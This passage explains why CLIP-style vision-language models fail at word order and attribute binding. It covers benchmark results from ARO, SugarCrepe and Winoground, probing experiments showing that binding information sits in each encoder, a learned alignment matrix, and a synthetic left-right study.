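In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) built ARO, a much larger and more uniform benchmark with over 50,000 test cases. They took photos from Visual Genome, whose annotators had marked objects, attributes and relations, and cropped each photo to the two relevant objects. The model had to choose between a correct description and one with the parts swapped. One test swaps the objects in a relation, turning "the horse is eating the grass" into "the grass is eating the horse". Another swaps attributes, so that a crouched cat beside an open door becomes an open cat beside a crouched door.

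CLIP chose correctly 63% of the time for relations and 62% for attributes, compared with 50% for guessing. Its average across spatial relations, such as "behind", was only 56%. BLIP has a similar weakness. It reached 88% on attributes but 56% on verbs, and for the photo of the horse, it assigned an 81% probability to the version in which the grass eats the horse.

In a third test, CLIP chose between the original caption of a COCO image and four versions with the words rearranged. It picked the original 46% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so it was somewhat sensitive to word order but still picked a scrambled caption more than half the time.

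### Why training seldom rewards word order

The contrastive loss only requires the right caption to match the image better than the other captions in its batch do. For a photo of a horse eating grass, the other captions might mention cars, kitchens and birthday cakes. Detecting a horse and grass is usually enough to pick the right one.

If the batch did include "the grass is eating the horse", and the model scored it the same as the correct caption, the correct caption's probability would fall to one half, assuming all the other captions had negligible probabilities. This would add log 2, or 0.69, to the loss for that image. But if this happened for only one image in 10,000, learning word order would lower the average loss by only 0.00007. The ideal score doesn't require the model to tell the two captions apart either, because the density ratio is undefined for a caption that never occurs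 in the training data.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues showed that word order matters little for ordinary retrieval. When they shuffled the words in COCO and Flickr30k captions, or in another test cut the images into pieces and rearranged the pieces, most models became only slightly worse at matching images with captions. They also cite an experiment in which Tejankar and colleagues trained contrastive models on unordered words instead of captions without significantly harming zero-shot classification. A model can thus learn to recognise objects from web captions without using their grammar.

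If a lack of suitable negatives causes the problem, adding them should help. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO, adding a copy of each image's caption with some words or phrases swapped, and including very similar images in the batch. Accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on relations and from 46% to 86% on COCO word order, with no substantial loss in ordinary classification and retrieval.

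### Tests that don't need the picture

Some of that improvement may come from learning to reject strange sentences. Most people can tell that "the grass is eating the horse" is the wrong caption without seeing the photo. A model trained to reject captions with swapped words could learn the same shortcut, since the swaps often produce nonsense. A high score on a test that uses such captions therefore doesn't prove that the model compared the sentence with the image.

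SugarCrepe addresses this by using wrong captions that are fluent and sensible. Winoground instead uses two pictures and two captions, with each caption correct for one picture. A model that ignores the pictures and always prefers the more natural sentence picks the same caption both times, so its text score is zero.

### Binding within each encoder

CLIP's failures could mean that its embeddings lack information about binding, or that the comparison between images and texts doesn't use that information. To find out which, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested the two encoders separately in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*.

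The researchers used computer-generated scenes with two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. When CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped, it was right between 50% and 56% of the time on three datasets. They then trained a linear probe for each kind of object to predict its colour or other attribute from the frozen embedding, and tested the probes on pairings of object and attribute that were not in the training data. On one of the datasets, CLEVR, the probes were 96% accurate with image embeddings and 100% with text embeddings.

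The paper compares these results with random guessing among eight colours, which gives about 12%. A stricter baseline identifies the two colours present but guesses which object has which. It would be right half the time, and the probes still did much better.

As a further control, the researchers trained new encoders to detect which attributes were present without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders still reached 66% for images and 85% for texts. An encoder can therefore keep a lot of information about binding that its training never required, so CLIP's high scores don't prove that contrastive training taught it to bind.

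They also tested whether the image embedding reveals a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. Other objects in the picture share its colour or its shape, so only the combination distinguishes it. A linear probe was more than 80% accurate with up to 35 objects, while zero-shot classification did no better than chance.

Two encoders can hold the same information without it affecting their similarity. Imagine embeddings with three numbers. The first represents the objects and colours present, the second is where the image encoder records the binding, and the third is where the text encoder records it:

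| Input | Red cube, blue sphere | Blue cube, red sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Image | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.8, −0.6, 0) |
| Text | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0.8, 0, −0.6) |

A probe can easily tell the two images apart, and the two texts as well. But each image has a similarity of 0.64 with both texts, because the binding number is in a different position in the image embeddings than in the text embeddings. Moving the text's third number to the second position raises the similarity of the correct pairs to 1 and lowers that of the wrong pairs to 0.28.

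Koishigarina and colleagues found that a similar correction works for CLIP. They kept both encoders frozen and learned a matrix A that multiplies the text embedding before the comparison:

$$s(x,y)=f_{\text{image}}(x)\cdot A f_{\text{text}}(y)$$

Training the linear map A with swapped captions as negatives raised accuracy on new pairings in the three synthetic datasets from 50–58% to 94–97%. The embeddings therefore already held most of the binding information that had seemed to be missing, in a form that a linear map could align.

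The improvement on real photos was smaller. This table compares ordinary CLIP with the added matrix, trained on COCO, and with Yuksekgonul and colleagues' fine-tuned model:

| Test | Guessing | CLIP | CLIP with matrix | Fine-tuned CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, attributes | 50% | 63% | 69% | 71% |
| ARO, relations | 50% | 63% | 82% | 81% |
| ARO, COCO word order | 20% | 48% | 81% | 86% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped parts | 50% | 62% | 74% | 75% |

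Training a single matrix was nearly as good as fine-tuning all of CLIP's parameters, but accuracy on attributes rose by only six points, so real photos must be difficult in ways the synthetic scenes aren't. Some of the gains could also come from spotting unnatural captions, though this is less of a concern for SugarCrepe. The matrix slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet and other tests with one main object.

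### Learning left and right

Simple artificial data make it easier to study whether contrastive training can teach a spatial relation from scratch. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, used rows of ten pixels as images. Each row contained one or two objects, each a single pixel with a number for its category. In the main experiment, a typical caption for two objects was "3 is on the left of 8".

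The models trained on single-object images of every category, but some categories never appeared in two-object images. The hardest test used pairs of these held-out categories. Accuracy rose as the training pairs covered more categories, while adding more arrangements of the same objects had little effect. A model can memorise each pair when there are only a few categories, but a general rule for order becomes more useful as the number of categories grows.

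To find that rule, the researchers simplified the image encoder to a single layer of attention, which is how a transformer mixes information from different positions. The image embedding comes from a weighted mixture of the positions. One part of the attention mechanism gave more weight to whatever was on the right, so swapping the two objects changed the mixture, which would not happen if their weights were equal. With weights of 0.3 for the left and 0.7 for the right, for example, "dog, cat" becomes 0.3 dog + 0.7 cat, and "cat, dog" becomes 0.7 dog + 0.3 cat.

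This preference came from an interaction between the embeddings for content and position. When the researchers removed it, the model could tell left from right only slightly better than chance. The experiment therefore shows one way contrastive training can encode order in a single vector, not just that a probe can find it there.

Learning order was far more useful on this training data than it is on web data. One set-up used 15 categories, which gave 210 ordered pairs with ten images each, plus 100 images of single objects. In a random batch of 50, the reverse of a given pair would appear about a fifth of the time. In web data, a caption and its exact reversal hardly ever appear in the same batch. The captions in the main experiment also always named the left object first, so the model could match the order of the names to the order of the objects without learning what "left" means.

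### Is one vector enough?

CLIP's separate encoders may contribute to its weakness, but they can't be the only cause. They compress a whole scene into one vector and a whole sentence into another before comparing them, whereas a model that processes the image and text together could check each phrase against the relevant part of the picture. Yet several models of this kind also did badly on Winoground, and the best of them, VinVL, had a group score of 14.50%, still below chance. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' results suggest that training without suitable negatives is an important cause.

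In principle, two vectors and a dot product can represent relations. Stuart and Wolf proved that this design can approximate almost any link between images and texts if the vectors have enough dimensions. Koishigarina and colleagues' matrix is a practical example, since a developer could build it into the text encoder's last layer and the model would still compare one image vector with one text vector.

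The number of dimensions limits how much detail an embedding can hold. Giving each combination of 1,000 objects and 100 attributes its own perpendicular direction would take 100,000 dimensions, while the embeddings of base-size CLIP have 512. An encoder can use directions that overlap slightly, but these interfere with each other more as a scene gains objects. Koishigarina and colleagues' probes fit this pattern, with accuracy on image embeddings falling from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. Accuracy on text embeddings stayed above 80%. Crowded scenes may therefore need more than one vector, but a shortage of dimensions can't explain why CLIP confuses a red cube and a blue sphere with a blue cube and a red sphere, because its image and text embeddings both encode which colour goes with which object.
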